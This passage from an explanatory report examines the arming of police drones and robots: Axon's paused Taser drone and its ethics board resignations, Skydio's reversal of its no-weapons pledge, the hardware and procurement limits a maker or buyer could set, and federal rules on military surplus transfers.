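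The board spent more than a year considering a proposal for police to test drones armed with Tasers. Barry Friedman, who chaired the board, told The Record that its members "unanimously understood" why police might want to use less-lethal force from a distance, and they saw a possible use in standoffs like the one in Dallas. But in the spring of 2022 a majority advised Axon against even a pilot study.

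A few weeks later a gunman attacked a primary school in Uvalde, Texas. Within ten days Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company was developing Taser drones to stop school shootings, a use the board had never considered. Friedman said he had "begged" Smith to consult the board first. Police Magazine reported that a human operator would make every decision to use force under Axon's plan, and that the company expected a working prototype in 2023 and a full system in 2024.

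Nine of the twelve members of Axon's ethics board resigned. On 6 June Smith paused the Taser drone project, according to MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022). He called the drone "an idea, not a product" in a statement that Government Fleet quoted.

The resignations achieved within days what the board's advice had not, but they also removed the people most likely to object next time. Axon replaced the board with an Ethics & Equity Advisory Council. In 2023, an Axon executive vice president ran the council, and it advised on "a limited number of products per year".

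After the pause, Axon wrote in April 2023 that it still saw opportunities for "less-lethal robotic payloads". That July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and ground robots, some of which can produce a bang as loud as a semi-automatic rifle to distract people. It also told shareholders that police could probably have used a less-lethal drone in place of lethal force in 57 per cent of fatal police shootings. Axon did not share the analysis, and the figure doesn't show how often officers would have chosen the drone. Officers in Chicago could have used Tasers in place of guns, but researchers found no clear fall in gun use there.

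Axon does not appear to have put a Taser drone on sale since. Axon's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists Tasers and drones as separate product categories, with no armed drone in either. The project could be dormant, or Axon could still be researching it. The company has set a goal of halving gun deaths between American police and the public by 2033, which gives it a reason to try again.

Smith could end the pause with another announcement. He would risk more resignations and bad publicity, but that risk is probably smaller than it was in 2022, because another company has since put pepper-spraying drones in schools.

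### Skydio and the military exception

More than 1,000 American public safety agencies use Skydio's drones, according to *Skydio Reaches Deployment in More Than 1,000 Public Safety Agencies* (McNabb, 2025). In July 2020 the company published a promise: "We will not put weapons on our drones". The promise was still on its website in June 2026, when chief executive Adam Bry said on a podcast that the company had got this wrong. By then the US Army had tested grenade droppers on Skydio drones, and Bry confirmed that some people inside the company had wanted to stop the tests, according to DroneXL's *Skydio CEO Walks Back A No-Weapons Promise On Decoder* (2026).

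Bry was answering a question about armies, not police. He argued that soldiers answer to elected leaders and are better placed than engineers to decide how to use a drone. He also thought that restrictions would drive away responsible buyers while enemies ignored the rules. He called the urge to write such policies "dangerously misguided".

EFF took his remarks to mean that Skydio would not restrict any of its customers, which goes further than what he said. But EFF is right that in much of the country, the decision to arm police drones currently depends more on company ethics than on law.

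Bry's argument is also weaker for police than for soldiers. An army that gives up a weapon may face an enemy who has kept it, but a police department that keeps Tasers off its drones has no rival department to fall behind, and the people it faces are mostly not flying armed drones. Bry could still argue that elected officials should decide, but city councils can do that only if they realise that the manufacturer may no longer be deciding for them.

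In November 2026 Axon invested $1.2 billion in Skydio, after the two companies had considered a full acquisition. Page (2026) reported in *Axon invests $1.2B in Skydio after companies reject acquisition* that Axon will become the only distributor of Skydio drones to public safety agencies in the United States and Canada. The stake carries no votes, so it doesn't let Axon order Skydio to design an armed drone, and nothing in the announced terms involves weapons. But Axon, which sells Tasers to American police, will now also sell them Skydio's drones. If Axon wrote a no-weapons clause into its police contracts, the clause would cover a large share of the market, but Axon could drop it whenever it wanted to sell Tasers and drones together.

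### What hardware can prevent

The six companies that signed the 2022 pledge did not say which technical features they would explore. According to the ACLU of Massachusetts, an early version of the Massachusetts bill would have allowed waivers for companies testing "anti-weaponization technologies", so the drafters evidently expected some testing.

A manufacturer can leave out anything designed to hold a weapon, such as a rail or a bracket that absorbs a gun's recoil. This makes it harder to aim a gun accurately, but a robot still needs somewhere to attach cameras and lights, and someone could attach a weapon there instead.

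A manufacturer can also lock the connector that supplies attachments with power and data. Each approved attachment would contain a chip with a secret key. The robot would send the chip a random number and supply power only if the reply could only have come from a genuine key. Printers use similar checks to reject other companies' ink cartridges.

A manufacturer can disable a robot remotely by sending a command that stops it, or by making it stop unless it receives new permission every few days. Police would have good reason to dislike this, because a lost connection might shut down a robot in the middle of a rescue, and a hacker who obtained the command could stop every robot of that model.

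A tamper-evident log records who drove the robot, when, and with which attachments. Each entry includes a short code calculated from the previous entry, so if someone alters an old entry, the later codes no longer match. The department could still rewrite the whole log if it held the only copy, so an outside auditor needs to receive the latest code regularly.

| Feature | Who can get round it | What it costs them |
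|---|---|---|
| No weapon mount | Anyone with tape, straps or a 3D printer | A few dollars and some time |
| Locked connector | Anyone who gives the weapon its own battery and trigger | Some technical skill, perhaps the warranty |
| Remote disabling | An operator who keeps the robot offline, or acts before the maker finds out | Possibly nothing |
| Tamper-evident log | Hard to alter if an outsider holds the codes, but it does not stop a weapon from firing | A record that investigators can use later |

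In the Army tests, which illustrate the first row, soldiers in Germany dropped live grenades from a Skydio drone with a 3D-printed attachment. Sacramento deputies needed only tape to attach a magnet to their drone.

These features could still do some good. A locked connector might deter a hobbyist who wants to mount a gun on a robot dog for a video, and it would make arming a police robot take deliberate work that somebody might question. A locked connector would not have stopped the Dallas bomb. As far as the published accounts show, the officers needed the robot only to carry about a pound of explosive down a hallway, which almost any robot with a gripper can do.

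Engineers could try to make a robot recognise when it is holding a weapon and stop moving. But a bomb squad's robot has to handle explosives and carry a disrupter, so a safeguard that protected suspects would also make the robot useless for bomb disposal.

A department that wants a robot only to look around can buy a very small one without an arm. The 1.2-pound Throwbot would struggle to carry a pound of explosive. But a robot strong enough to take a telephone to someone's door can usually carry a small bomb too, so no weight limit would rule out bombs and still allow phone deliveries, the most humane use of these machines.

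Remote disabling would not have helped in Dallas either, because the SWAT team improvised its plan during the standoff and the manufacturer had no way of knowing about it. A log would have recorded the robot's trip down the hallway, but nobody disputes that the trip happened. Logs would be more useful after incidents that get little publicity, such as when a robot releases gas or pins somebody.

### What buyers can refuse to pay for

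A city can refuse to buy armed robots and set conditions in its contracts for unarmed ones. It might bar the seller from supplying weapon attachments and require it to send the robot's logs to an auditor outside the police department. A later council could reverse these decisions, but in most cities it would have to vote in public, which is politically harder than a police chief deciding to arm a robot during a standoff.

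A purchasing rule also has to cover gifts and loans. San Diego's TAC-CAT was a gift from the local SWAT association, and before the killing, Dallas officers used a robot on loan from the ATF to put charges on doors. A rule that applied only to the city's own spending would miss both machines. California's AB 481 does cover borrowed equipment.

State and federal governments have similar influence through grants, which have paid for bomb-squad robots in Seattle and North Carolina. An agency that awards such grants could forbid recipients to use the robots as weapons and demand its money back if they did. The condition would apply only to robots bought with the grant. A department could avoid it by using its own money or finding a donor, and the next administration could drop it from future grants. Governments can also use grants to encourage the use of force, as Florida did by paying for its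 school drones.

### Limits on military surplus

The Pentagon's 1033 program has given police hundreds of bomb-disposal robots, and presidents have repeatedly changed its rules by executive order. Barack Obama restricted transfers of military equipment in January 2015. Donald Trump rescinded Obama's order in 2017, Joe Biden restored its requirements in 2022, and Trump rescinded those in January 2025. Sixteen days later, the agency that runs the program told states that the added requirements no longer applied.

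The U.S. Congress could make the limits more durable, but the *Stop Militarizing Our Streets Act of 2026*, which Democrats introduced on 5 March, would not do so. Its official purpose is to restrict the Pentagon's sale and procurement of certain weapons and ammunition. According to PolicyRisk, it would bar the Pentagon and government-owned plants from selling military-grade assault weapons to commercial dealers. It does not address surplus equipment for police and would not affect police robots.

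A bill with a similar name, the *Stop Militarizing Law Enforcement Act* (2026), would limit surplus transfers. Hank Johnson, a Georgia Democrat, introduced it two days earlier, and the House sent it to the Armed Services Committee. His office called this a reintroduction in *Congressman Johnson reintroduces critical bill to de-militarize police* (2026), so earlier versions had evidently failed.

Johnson's bill would stop the Pentagon from giving police explosives, grenades, or drones that are "armored, weaponized, or both". To receive other surplus equipment, a local department would have to describe its expected use, give residents 30 days' notice and get approval from its city council or another local governing body. The restrictions would still apply if one agency passed the equipment to another. Police would never own controlled equipment, and they would have to return surplus property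 within 30 days if the Justice Department began investigating a civil-liberties violation that involved it.

The return rule could work if the Pentagon knows where its equipment is. It recalled and destroyed 240 gun silencers under Biden's order. But Lowande found that thousands of controlled items vanish from police inventories every few months, and the Pentagon can't recall a robot that is missing from the records.

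The bill also does not mention ground robots. An unarmed bomb robot is not a weaponised drone, though it might fall under the bill's limits on "controlled vehicles", a term left undefined. Police could still get some of those vehicles by certifying that they needed them for a specific public safety purpose, had completed approved training and would not use them on routine patrol. Opponents would need Congress as well as the president to repeal such a law, but a police department could avoid it simply by buying its own robot, as Dallas probably did, and using explosives from its bomb squad's stores.
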